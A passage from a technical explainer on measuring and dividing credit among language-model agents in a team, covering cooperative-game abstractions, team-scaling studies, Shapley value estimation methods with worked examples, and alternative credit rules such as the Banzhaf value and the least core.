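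The test favoured the models. They trained on 3,570 trios, half of all possible line-ups, so the training data included about 17 of the 34 trios containing any given pair of agents. The test trios were new combinations of pairs that the models already had plenty of data on. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would forecast for two agents that have never worked together, and few developers of language-model teams could afford to run half of all possible line-ups.

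### A test on basketball line-ups

The second test used 7,380 games from six seasons of NBA basketball. Yan and colleagues represented each team by its five starting players. They fitted the Bradley–Terry version to 80% of the games, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%.

Pairwise interactions mattered much less here. The average negative log-likelihood, an error measure on which a coin toss scores 0.693, was 0.631 for the additive model, 0.627 for the order-2 model and 0.63 for DeepSets. An order-3 model did no better than the order-2 model. The models picked the winner about 65% of the time, a rate Yan and colleagues attribute to how evenly matched the teams are.

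Nobody can rerun a season with different line-ups, so Yan and colleagues tested the weights on All-Star teams instead. Fans and analysts vote for these teams each year, and the data did not include All-Star exhibition games. The order-2 model rated the teams far above the 99th percentile of 1,000 random line-ups. The ratings dropped a lot when the researchers replaced each All-Star with a random teammate from the same club, so the model had learned something about individual players and not only which clubs tend to win. But All-Stars are the league's best-known players, and a model with no pair weights might pass the same test. The test is therefore weak evidence that the order-2 model can tell which players suit each other.

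They also computed each player's Shapley value and found that it rose with three outside measures of a player's worth: value over replacement player (an estimate of what a team would lose by swapping the player for a substitute), win shares (the part of a team's wins that analysts attribute to the player) and the logarithm of salary. Some agreement with the first two is expected, because they also depend on how the player's team performs.

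### When the records mislead

Yan and colleagues warn that the way basketball coaches choose line-ups can distort the weights. A coach may rest a star against a weak opponent, for example, and the same players tend to start together year after year. If two players always appear together, it is impossible to determine from the results which of them is responsible.

The same thing happens when a developer assigns agents to tasks. Suppose a strong coder solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak coder solves 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the developer sends all the hard tasks to the strong coder and all the easy ones to the weak coder, their recorded success rates will be 50% and 70%. A model fitted to those records would rank the weak coder higher, and more records of the same kind would only increase confidence in the mistake. Running randomly chosen line-ups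 on the same tasks avoids the problem. The simulated test avoided it because Yan and colleagues ran every trio.

### When the forecast is settled but the credit is not

A model can forecast well without its weights being the right ones. Yan and colleagues say that a set of results identifies the weights if only one set of weights fits them best. For a game that truly has order k, they prove two theorems:

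- If the results cover all teams of at least k different sizes, each between k and n − 1 agents, they identify the weights.
- If the results cover fewer than k different sizes, they do not always identify the weights.

The proof of the first theorem shows that the regression has as many independent rows as columns. The second theorem can be proved by counting. With five agents, an order-2 model has 15 weights, 5 for the agents and 10 for the pairs. Running all five teams of four gives only 5 results, and adding the full team gives 6. These six runs are the usual leave-one-out experiment, which cannot show which agents complement each other. Running each agent alone as well as every team of four gives 10 results, which is still too few, so the first theorem restricts the team sizes.

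Both experiments by Yan and colleagues used teams of a single size, three in the simulation and five in basketball, so neither could uniquely determine the weights of an order-2 model. In any model fitted to trios, for example, lowering agent 1's own weight by 2d and raising each of its pair weights by d leaves every predicted score unchanged. A trio that contains agent 1 contains two of its pairs, so its score changes by −2d + d + d = 0, and the other trios don't use these weights. The credit does change. In any trio that contains agent 1, agent 1's Shapley value changes by −2d + d/2 + d/2 = −d, and each teammate's rises by d/2.

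For example, suppose three agents solve 60 tasks together. One model gives each agent an own weight of 20 and every pair a weight of 0, so each agent's credit is 20. Setting d = 10 lowers agent 1's own weight to 0 and raises its two pair weights to 10, which changes the credits to 10, 25 and 25. Both models predict 60 for the trio, so data on trios alone cannot distinguish them.

Some comparisons between pair weights stay the same, however, because shifting agent 1's weights raises all of its pair weights equally. If agents 1 and 2 trained together, and so did agents 3 and 4, then ω(1,2) + ω(3,4) − ω(1,3) − ω(2,4) is the same in every model that fits equally well. The finding that agents coordinate better with their original teammates therefore holds in all of these models, although the credit given to any one agent varies between them.

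To get a single answer for basketball, Yan and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, the penalty is 1,200 for the first model and 1,000 for the second, so regularisation favours the second. Setting all six weights to 10 lowers the penalty to 600 and again gives everyone a credit of 20. The method favours small weights for convenience, though, and the game results can't show whether the chosen answer is right. The correlations with salary and win shares give some reassurance that the basketball credits are sensible.

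A better solution is to run teams of a second size. The shift lowers the predicted score of any pair containing agent 1 by d, so results from pairs would reveal it. In the simulated world there are 36 possible shifts, one for each agent, and running the three pairs inside each of the 12 original teams would give 36 results, just enough to determine all the shifts. This assumes that the same pair weights hold for teams of two and three. Running pairs also requires deciding how a pair should work without its third member, so the absent-agent rule affects the credit even when the forecasts concern only full trios.

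Yan and colleagues also prove that if the coalitions are a random sample of all sizes, far fewer results, roughly in proportion to the number of agents, are enough to estimate most coalition values approximately. They prefer the stricter theorems for assigning credit because a guarantee about most coalitions still allows the estimate for one of them to be very wrong, and errors in v carry over into the Shapley values.

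### Forecasting larger teams

The theorems assume that the game has order k. If it does not, a model can fit every small team perfectly and still be badly wrong about a larger one. In the three-agent example, an order-2 model fitted to the single agents and pairs matches all six scores but predicts 50 + 40 + 35 = 125 for the full team, which is more than the 100 tasks available. The true score is 50.

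Including the full team in the data helps, but the predictions are still wrong. A least-squares fit to all seven scores predicts 60.7 for the full team and 39.3 for the planner and coder alone. Both teams actually solve 50, so a developer who trusted the model would add a reviewer that contributes nothing.

An order-2 model can also predict too low a score. Suppose three models each answer 60% of questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and a perfect judge picks a correct answer whenever there is one. One model scores 60%, two score 84% and three score 93.6%. Each pair's weight is 84 − (60 + 60) = −36, so an order-2 model fitted to the smaller teams predicts 3 × 60 − 3 × 36 = 72% for all three. Anyone relying on that prediction would leave out the third model, which adds almost 10 points.

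A forecast for a team of a given size is therefore much safer if the data include some teams of that size. Neither of Yan and colleagues' experiments tested forecasts for a size missing from the data.

### Choosing the order

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers of Yan and colleagues' paper wanted guidance on choosing the order. Another pointed out that, by the paper's own results, orders above 2 did not seem to matter in practice, and that the order-2 model was already known. A reviewer who doubted the work's novelty listed earlier research on compact descriptions of cooperative games, and one complained that readers had to judge the basketball correlations by eye. Three of the four reviewers favoured acceptance, and the meta-review judged that the authors' response dealt with many of the fourth's concerns.

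Yan and colleagues present their contribution as learning v from data and bounding the resulting errors, which the earlier work did not do. They advise using the lowest order that seems suitable, because the number of results needed grows quickly with the order. Their basketball test also suggests a practical way to choose the order, which is to raise it until the error on held-out teams stops falling. This method can only show whether the extra weights help for teams like the ones already in the data.

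With 100 players, an order-2 (pairwise) model has 5,050 weights, which is manageable, but an order-3 model has 166,750. Pairwise models are therefore attractive for large pools, even when interactions among three or more players affect performance.

### When adding language-model agents helps

Developers often face the more basic decision of whether to use a team of language models at all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using four ways of organising a team and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the team designs.

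| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents, outputs combined | Orchestrator directs the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
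| WorkBench (office work) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, but the standard deviation was 37.5%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately before an orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting, by contrast, is a sequence of steps that depend on each other. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. Their messages used up a budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

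Kim and colleagues then tried to predict success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination, such as the extra work that communication creates. On configurations left out of the fit, the prediction explained 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373), or 41% with a measure of ability based on the benchmarks themselves. A version with only general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added very little.

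The full model was better at predicting which arrangement would be best. It chose correctly for 87% of the left-out configurations, against 54% for a model that used only the language model's ability and 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the training data. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark at a time, which matches the situation of a developer with a new kind of task, the model could not predict absolute success rates reliably.

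Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. One exception was on WorkBench, where agents that debated beat a single agent by 5.6% even though the single agent solved 62.9% of tasks. Another was on Terminal-Bench, where an orchestrated team did worse than a single agent whose success rate was well below the threshold.

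The 45% figure is also less precise than it looks. It comes from dividing the estimated effect of adding agents by the estimated rate at which that effect shrinks as the single agent improves. The first estimate is not reliably different from zero (0.040, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155), and the second lost its statistical significance when Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. It is reasonable to expect smaller gains from a team when one agent already does well, but the difference between a single-agent score of 44% and one of 46% should not decide whether to use a team.

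### How many agents

Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one agent to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size when its agents debated. The number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team can do very little thinking.

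*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern for teams in which every agent runs on the same model. Performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of team size. The best size depended on the task. On abstract algebra and formal logic, going from one agent to eight reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B by 27.45%. On fact-recall tasks, accuracy fell at first but partly recovered as teams grew.

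An order-2 model can produce this rise and fall with two numbers if the agents are identical. Suppose each agent has an own weight of 20 tasks and each pair has a weight of −5, because agents duplicate work and distract each other. A team of n agents then scores 20n − 5n(n − 1)/2, so teams of one to six score 20, 35, 45, 50, 50 and 45. A developer could estimate both weights from runs with one agent and with two. But the same formula predicts that nine agents would solve nothing, which is implausible for agents that can solve tasks alone. A small pilot can suggest that returns are diminishing, but it can't show up to what team size the formula holds.

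*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law designed for pilot tests. Its two parameters, c and β, describe how many of a team's N agents contribute independent evidence, given that agents often give the same answers or make the same mistakes. If β is close to 0, the amount of independent evidence stops growing as the team gets larger, so adding more agents wastes money. If β is above 0, additional agents still contribute something. The law measures how much new evidence a larger team has, not how well the team uses it.

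### Which models to combine

Correlated mistakes also help to predict which models will work well together, and a developer can measure them without running any teams. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, chose three-model teams from 11 open-weight models by testing each model alone on the same questions. Their main measure of similarity between two models is Yule's Q:

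Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of questions that both models get right, N₀₀ the number that both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only one gets right. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Q is 1 if they fail on the same 20 questions, 0 if they fail together on 4, as expected by chance, and −1 if they never fail together. A team's selection score is the sum of its members' average accuracy, a bonus for low Q, and a smaller bonus for pairs of models that spread their probability differently over the possible answers.

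This method is close to an order-2 abstraction, with accuracy replacing own weights and dissimilarity replacing pair weights. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, teams chosen this way scored 75.52%, against 74.72% for teams of the three most accurate models, a gain of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). On six further benchmarks, the gain was 0.31 points. Random teams scored 71.94% on the first seven, so choosing by accuracy alone gave 2.78 of the 3.58 points gained over random teams. The strongest models also tended to be the most alike, which limits what a team of the best individual models can achieve. The gain might have been larger with more varied candidates, since all 11 were of similar size.

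The members of these teams never talk to each other, because a formula combines their answers. Conversation makes a team's score harder to predict from its members' separate results. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) examines how far real discussions fall short of an upper bound on the team's accuracy, which is the share of problems that at least one member answers correctly before any discussion. For its four-member teams, the bound was roughly 5–19% above the best single member. A developer can calculate the bound without running any discussions, and if it is barely above the best member's score, a discussion can improve on that score only slightly.

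*The Geometry of Dialogue* (2025) groups models by their conversations with each other, without needing test questions for the task or any knowledge of how the models were trained. Teams from these groups were more accurate than random teams and nearly as accurate as teams that people assembled from the models' known specialities.

When agents have different roles, the effect of the pairing can be far larger than the effect of either model. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tested teams in which one model writes a plan and another carries it out. These are some of its success rates on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require external tools:

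| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 35.4% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 51.3% | 66.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 63.2% | 70.3% | 68.5% |

Of the three executors, Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst at executing GPT-5.4's plans and the best at executing MiniMax-M2.7's. An additive model fitted to the nine results cannot capture this reversal, because it gives each planner and each executor a single score. It predicts 51% for GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6, which actually scored 35.4%, and it ranks MiniMax-M2.7 in both roles first, though that team scored 12 points below the best one. The paper's text gives 76.2% for the best mixed team and 68.2% for GPT-5.4 in both roles. Both figures are lower than those in its table, but the gap between the two teams is similar.

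With two roles and six candidate models there are only 36 pairings, so a developer can run them all. With four roles there are 1,296 line-ups. A statistical model with an effect for each candidate in each role and for each combination of candidates in two roles has 171 free weights, so a few hundred well-chosen runs could be enough to forecast the other line-ups, provided that combinations of three or four candidates have no large additional effects. Keeping some line-ups out of the fit and comparing their real scores with the forecasts would test that assumption.

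## Computing Shapley values from a limited number of runs

A team of ten agents has 1,023 non-empty coalitions. Testing each on 100 tasks takes 102,300 team runs, and an eleventh agent would roughly double that number. A developer can save money by running only some of the coalitions, which causes sampling error, or by testing each coalition on fewer tasks, which makes its score noisier. Testing each coalition on more tasks reduces the noise but not the sampling error, and some noise remains even if every coalition is run.

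Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe a game in which every coalition scores 0 except possibly one. To guarantee an estimate within a factor of two of the true Shapley values, a method might have to try every coalition to find out whether any has a nonzero score. Practical methods therefore offer weaker guarantees and do best when the scores follow a regular pattern.

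### Running every coalition

The exact method runs every coalition and puts the scores into the Shapley formula. It is usually the right choice for teams of five to seven agents, since five agents have 31 coalitions and seven have 127. Sampling would not help in the three-agent example, because 100 random joining orders would keep revisiting the same seven coalitions.

Developers can also use the exact method for larger teams if they can compute a coalition's score from stored answers. *Crowd IQ* (Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues, 2012) used the answers of British teenagers who had each taken a 60-question intelligence test alone. In the simpler version, a group's answer to each question was its members' most common answer, and v(S) was the IQ score of the combined answers. Scoring another group only required recounting the votes, so 600 stored answers from ten people are enough to score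 all 1,023 groups. The same approach works for language models that answer separately and vote, but not for a planner and a coder, because the coder's program depends on the plan.

### Sampling joining orders

Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada proposed in 2009 drawing joining orders at random and averaging each agent's marginal contributions. For each order, the developer runs the first agent alone, then the first two together, and so on up to the full team. Each order gives one marginal contribution per agent, and the estimated credits always add up to the full team's score.

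The sampling error depends on how much an agent's marginal contribution varies between orders. The planner's contributions in the six orders of the three-agent example are 0, 0, 50, 15, 40 and 15, with an average of 20. The squared differences from 20 are 400, 400, 900, 25, 400 and 25. Their average is 358.3, so the standard deviation is √358.3, or 18.9. The standard error after m orders is 18.9/√m, which is 1.9 after 100 orders, and halving it takes four times as many orders.

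*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) gives guarantees that hold for any finite number of samples. If the developer knows the variance σ² of an agent's marginal contributions, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error of ε or more to σ²/(mε²), where m is the number of sampled orders. If the developer knows only the range r between the smallest and largest contributions, Hoeffding's inequality limits it to 2·exp(−2mε²/r²). To be 95% sure that the planner's credit is within 5 tasks of the true value, the developer needs 287 orders under the first formula and 185 under the second, compared with about 55 under the usual normal approximation. The two guarantees require more orders because they cover every possible distribution with that variance or range.

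Maleki and colleagues also propose stratified sampling, which samples separately for each coalition size. The planner always adds 0 when it joins first and 15 when it joins last, so only its contribution when it joins second varies, between 40 and 50. With 33 samples for each position, the standard error of its estimated Shapley value is 0.29, compared with 1.9 for 100 random orders. Stratifying helps less when contributions vary a lot between coalitions of the same size.

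Sampling joining orders suits a developer who wants unbiased credits with simple error bars. But it is wasteful, because each coalition score helps to estimate the credit of at most two agents, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. For ten agents, 100 orders require up to 611 coalition scores, more than half of the 1,023 needed to compute the credits exactly.

### Regression on sampled coalitions

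Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, uses every score to estimate every agent's credit. It relies on a 1988 result by Abraham Charnes and colleagues that the Shapley values are the solution of a regression. Among all divisions x that add up to the full team's score, they minimise

Σ w(S) × [v(S) − sum of xᵢ for the agents in S]²

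over every coalition except the empty one and the full team. The weight w(S) is 1 divided by |S| × (n − |S|) × the number of coalitions of that size.

In the three-agent example, all six weights are 1/6. The unweighted squared differences add up to 1,100 with the Shapley values, which is the minimum for any division of 50, and to 1,158 with an equal split. The Shapley values are a poor additive model of this team, since they predict that the planner and coder together solve 37.5 tasks, when they actually solve 50. The regression still gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition.

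Kernel SHAP runs a sample of coalitions and solves the regression on those alone. It draws them in proportion to w(S), so with ten agents about 20% of the sample are single agents and 7% are coalitions of five. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP draws every coalition size equally often, about 11% of the time each. They based these shares on each coalition's leverage score, a standard measure of how much one data point can influence a regression. They prove that a number of coalition scores roughly proportional to n log n is enough to get the regression's error close to its minimum.

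They tested the methods on eight datasets, where the players were a model's input features. On one dataset with ten features, each method could use about 100 of the 1,024 subsets. The error below is the sum of the squared errors in the credits divided by the sum of the squared true credits. It is averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.0553 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairing | 0.0490 |
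| Kernel SHAP as optimised in the SHAP software library | 0.0093 |
| Sampled joining orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.0088 |
| Kernel SHAP with pairing | 0.0044 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0023 |

Most of the improvement comes from pairing, which means that whenever the developer runs a coalition, they also run its complement, the team made up of everyone else. The planner's Shapley value shows why this helps, because it can be rearranged into comparisons between complements:

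(50 − 0)/3 + (0 − 35)/3 + (50 − 0)/6 + (40 − 0)/6 = 20.

These terms compare the full team with no agents, the planner with the coder and reviewer, the planner and coder with the reviewer, and the planner and reviewer with the coder. If a coalition and its complement both solved 10 more tasks, no agent's credit would change. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that this holds in every game and that pairing each coalition with its complement makes the regression ignore the part of the scores that doesn't affect credit.

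Leverage SHAP is a good default when a team is too large for the exact method and the developer can run perhaps 5 to 20 coalitions per agent. But the evidence for it comes from explaining predictions, and teams of agents may be harder. Musco and Witter's bound on the error in the credits depends on how badly an additive model fits, relative to how much the agents' credits differ. On the four small datasets where they measured this ratio, at least three quarters of the values were about 1 or lower. In the three-agent example it is about 19, because the agents' contributions overlap heavily and their credits are close together.

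### Adding weights for pairs and trios

The regression can also include interaction weights for groups of agents. A game is k-additive if it has no interaction weights for groups larger than k, so a k-additive model is the same as a cooperative game abstraction of order k. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) fits such a model to sampled coalitions and uses the model's Shapley values as the estimate. These can be computed by splitting each interaction weight equally among the members of its group.

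Unlike an ordinary least-squares fit, their method uses the Kernel SHAP weights and forces the model to match the full team's score. Both differences matter when the model is too simple. The table shows an order-2 model of the three-agent example fitted in three ways.

| Fit | Predicted score of the full team | Credits (planner, coder, reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs only | 125 | 45, 42.5, 37.5 |
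| All seven coalitions, ordinary least squares | 60.7 | 23.6, 21.1, 16.1 |
| All seven coalitions, Pelegrina and colleagues' method | 50 | 20, 17.5, 12.5 |

The model in the last row gives exact credits even though it predicts 12.5 tasks too many for each single agent and 12.5 too few for each pair. Because a model can give accurate credits and poor forecasts, a developer who needs both should check the forecasts separately.

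Pelegrina and colleagues prove that their method is exact for k up to 3 when the regression includes every coalition, even if the game is not k-additive. They give no guarantee for a sample of coalitions. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves the same exactness result for a similar method with any choice of groups. It also shows that Kernel SHAP with pairing gives exactly the same credits as a paired regression that includes all the pair weights, so a developer who already uses pairing benefits only from adding weights for trios or larger groups.

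In Pelegrina and colleagues' tests on games with 9 to 14 players, k = 3 was usually the best choice, though Kernel SHAP did better on two datasets until the number of coalitions became large. They conclude that no method is best everywhere. With ten agents, an order-3 model has 175 weights and needs at least about that many coalition scores. It is worth trying when the developer can compute several hundred scores but not all of them, which in practice means teams of more than ten.

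Developers can also fit a more flexible model and correct its errors. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit decision trees to the sampled scores, compute the trees' Shapley values, and add an estimate of the Shapley values of the trees' errors. In the second row of the table, the model gives each agent 3.57 tasks too many, and this correction would remove the excess. The method's error was up to 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, but with few samples it did worse than Kernel SHAP. The newer method of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues had the best average rank in a benchmark that allowed about 100 scores per player. For ten agents that would be about 1,000 scores, so the developer might as well run all 1,023 coalitions.

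A developer who has already fitted an abstraction to past results can compute Shapley values from it without new runs. Yan and colleagues point out that these values are a weighted sum, whereas a neural network such as DeepSets has to predict the score of every coalition. The extra work is small for a team of five, which needs only 31 predictions. Computing credits from a fitted model is the right choice when new runs are impossible, as with the basketball records, but the model's errors carry over to the credits. The first row of the table shows how large these errors can be when the data leave out the full team.

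### Noise in the scores

Most of these comparisons treat v(S) as a fixed number. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) instead models how each participant's data vary and takes more samples for the participants whose values vary most. The scores of language-model teams also vary between runs and between sets of tasks.

Consider whether the planner really deserves more credit than the coder. Subtracting the coder's Shapley formula from the planner's leaves

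½ × [v(planner) − v(coder)] + ½ × [v(planner and reviewer) − v(coder and reviewer)],

which is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 35) = 2.5 tasks. The scores of the full team and of the planner and coder together cancel out, so measuring them more precisely does not help with this comparison.

Suppose the developer tests each coalition on 100 tasks, chosen independently for each coalition. If a coalition solves a share p of tasks, the variance of the number it solves is 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 24 for the planner and reviewer and 22.75 for the coder and reviewer. Single agents always score 0, so they add no noise. The variance of the difference in credit is (24 + 22.75)/4 = 11.7, so the standard error is 3.4, which is larger than the difference of 2.5. For the difference to be two standard errors, the standard error must fall to 1.25. That takes (3.42/1.25)² ≈ 7.5 times as many tasks, or about 750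 per coalition.

Running the coalitions on the same tasks can reduce this number considerably, because an unusually hard set of tasks then lowers both scores. Only the tasks that one pair solves and the other fails affect the comparison. Suppose both pairs solve the same 30 tasks, the planner and reviewer solve another 10, and the coder and reviewer solve another 5. The variance of the difference in their scores is 100 × (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) = 14.75, compared with 46.75 for independent tasks. The standard error of the difference in credit falls from 3.4 to 1.9, and about 240 tasks per coalition are enough. Using the same tasks would not help if one pair's success on a task made the other's no more likely.

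When a developer samples joining orders, both kinds of error contribute to the result. If every coalition score comes from r runs, the variance of an agent's estimated credit is

(variance between orders + noise variance of one run / r) / number of orders.

For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest at r = 1. Extra runs are therefore better used on new orders than on repeating old ones, as long as each run draws a new task at random and there are too many coalitions to run them all.

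Regression methods also tolerate some noise. When Musco and Witter added increasingly large random errors to every score, all the methods became less accurate, but Leverage SHAP remained the most accurate in almost every case. In each test, the errors were independent and had the same typical size for every score, so the results do not cover systematic errors, such as a workflow bug that makes a team fail whenever a particular agent is missing.

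### How errors in v affect the credits

In their 2020 paper, Yan and colleagues calculate how far errors in the coalition values can distort the Shapley values. Let E be the sum of the squared errors in all 2ⁿ coalition values. In the worst case, the sum of the squared errors in the n credits is at most

2E/n.

For errors that scatter over the coalitions, they prove a much smaller limit on the average:

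(6/n) × (κ₁/κ₀) × E/2ⁿ.

Here κ₁ and κ₀ are the highest and lowest probability densities among error patterns with the same E. Their ratio is 1 if all such patterns are equally likely.

With ten agents and every coalition value wrong by 5 tasks, E is 1,024 × 25 = 25,600. The typical error per agent is up to 22.6 tasks under the worst-case formula and 1.2 tasks under the average-case formula with a ratio of 1. The worst case occurs when all the error is in the values of the full team and the empty coalition, because the Shapley value divides the difference between these two among all the agents.

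The average-case formula can underestimate the error in the credits when the model is too simple. The order-2 model fitted to single agents and pairs is wrong only about the full team, which it overestimates by 75 tasks. It gives each agent 25 tasks too many, so the squared errors in the credits add up to 1,875. This is within the worst-case limit of 3,750, but the average-case formula underestimates it at 1,406 because the model's error is all in one coalition instead of scattered across many.

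Both formulas also require a value for E, and a developer who has run only some of the coalitions doesn't know how wrong the model is about the others. The formulas limit the total error over all agents, so they can't show whether one agent's lead of 2.5 tasks over another is real. They don't cover the error from sampling joining orders. They also take the absent-agent rule as given, so a developer who picked the wrong rule could have a tiny E and still credit the wrong agent.

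The worst case does suggest giving extra runs to the smallest and largest coalitions, because their scores have the most weight in each agent's credit. In a team of ten, the full team's score has a weight of 1/10, while the score of any one coalition of five has a weight of 1/1,260. *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) extends Yan and colleagues' worst-case bound to the case where the smallest and largest coalitions have exact scores. If these include all coalitions of one agent and all those missing one agent, the worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^1.5 as the number of agents n grows, instead of 1/√n. For ten agents, this means carefully measuring the full team, the ten single agents and the ten teams of nine, which is 21 coalitions in total.

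## Choosing a rule for dividing the credit

Even when every coalition's exact score is known, we still have to choose a rule for dividing the credit. Four common rules each divide it differently among the planner, coder and reviewer. The table also applies them to another made-up team of one planner and two interchangeable coders. A coalition from that team solves 60 tasks if it includes the planner and at least one coder, and 0 otherwise.

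| Rule | Planner, coder, reviewer | Total | Planner, coder A, coder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out difference | 15, 10, 0 | 25 | 60, 0, 0 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 20, 17.5, 12.5 | 50 | 40, 10, 10 | 60 |
| Banzhaf value | 26.25, 23.75, 18.75 | 68.75 | 45, 15, 15 | 75 |
| Least core | 23.3, 18.3, 8.3 | 50 | 60, 0, 0 | 60 |

The full teams solve 50 and 60 tasks. Only the Shapley value and the least core are certain to divide exactly that amount.

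### What each rule measures

The first three rules in the table are averages of marginal contributions. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes this family, called semivalues. A semivalue averages an agent's marginal contributions to coalitions of each size, then takes a weighted average across the sizes. The planner adds 0 when it joins an empty team, 45 on average when it joins one teammate, and 15 when it joins both. The Shapley value weights these three numbers equally. The Banzhaf value gives them weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because two of the four coalitions that the planner can join contain one teammate. The leave-one-out difference puts all the weight on the last number. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose credits always add up to the full team's score.

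The leave-one-out difference works for deciding whether to drop one agent, but it is unsafe for deciding whether to drop several at once. Each of the two coders has a difference of 0, but dropping every agent with a difference of 0 would lose all 60 tasks.

The Shapley value suits a developer who wants the credits to add up to the whole score. It gives each spare coder 10 because a coder adds 60 in only one of the six joining orders, the one where it joins after the planner and before the other coder. With only one coder, the planner and coder would get 30 each, so adding an identical coder cuts the original coder's credit by two thirds. This matters when agents earn money for their work.

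The Banzhaf value is what an agent adds on average if every other agent is equally likely to be present or absent. It suits a large pool of agents whose line-up changes unpredictably. The sum of the agents' Banzhaf values has no direct meaning, but the values are robust to noise because every coalition has the same weight. Suppose the scores of a ten-agent team's coalitions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 tasks. Each agent's credit then has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 tasks under the Banzhaf value and 0.95 under the Shapley value, where the full team's score alone has a weight of 1/10.

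The least core makes the largest shortfall between what any group could achieve alone and the credit it receives as small as possible. In the two-coder team, it gives the planner all the credit. The planner and either coder could achieve 60 without the other coder, so giving one coder any credit would leave the planner and the other coder with less than 60. The planner is in the same position as the holder of the only left glove in the glove market. If the developer treats the coders as a single player, the core contains every split between that player and the planner.

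### The least core and the nucleolus

A coalition's shortfall is the score it could achieve alone minus the total credit of its members. The least core is the solution of a linear program, which finds the credits x and the smallest number ε such that

- the credits add up to the full team's score, and
- every coalition S receives at least v(S) − ε.

For the planner, coder and reviewer, the three pairs must receive at least 50 − ε, 40 − ε and 35 − ε. As before, the pairs' credits add up to 100, so 100 ≥ 125 − 3ε, and ε must be at least 25/3, or about 8.3. When ε equals 25/3, each pair gets exactly its minimum, so only one division is possible.

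The least core often contains many divisions. Suppose the full team solves 80 tasks and the pairs still solve 50, 40 and 35. The core is then non-empty, and the reviewer's credit can be anything from 0 to 30. *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) defines the least core in a way that makes it the same as the core in this case, so the developer needs a way to choose one division.

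One option is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. It makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on through all the coalitions. This always gives a single answer. Yan and Procaccia instead pick the division with the smallest sum of squared credits, called the egalitarian least core. With 80 tasks, the choice matters a great deal:

| Rule | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
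|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Nucleolus | 33.3 | 28.3 | 18.3 |
| Egalitarian least core | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

All three divisions are in the core. The egalitarian one gives every agent the same credit, although the planner contributes more to every pair than the reviewer does. If a developer reports "the core's credits" for a team like this, those credits depend mostly on the rule used to choose one division from the core.

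### Why the core is usually empty

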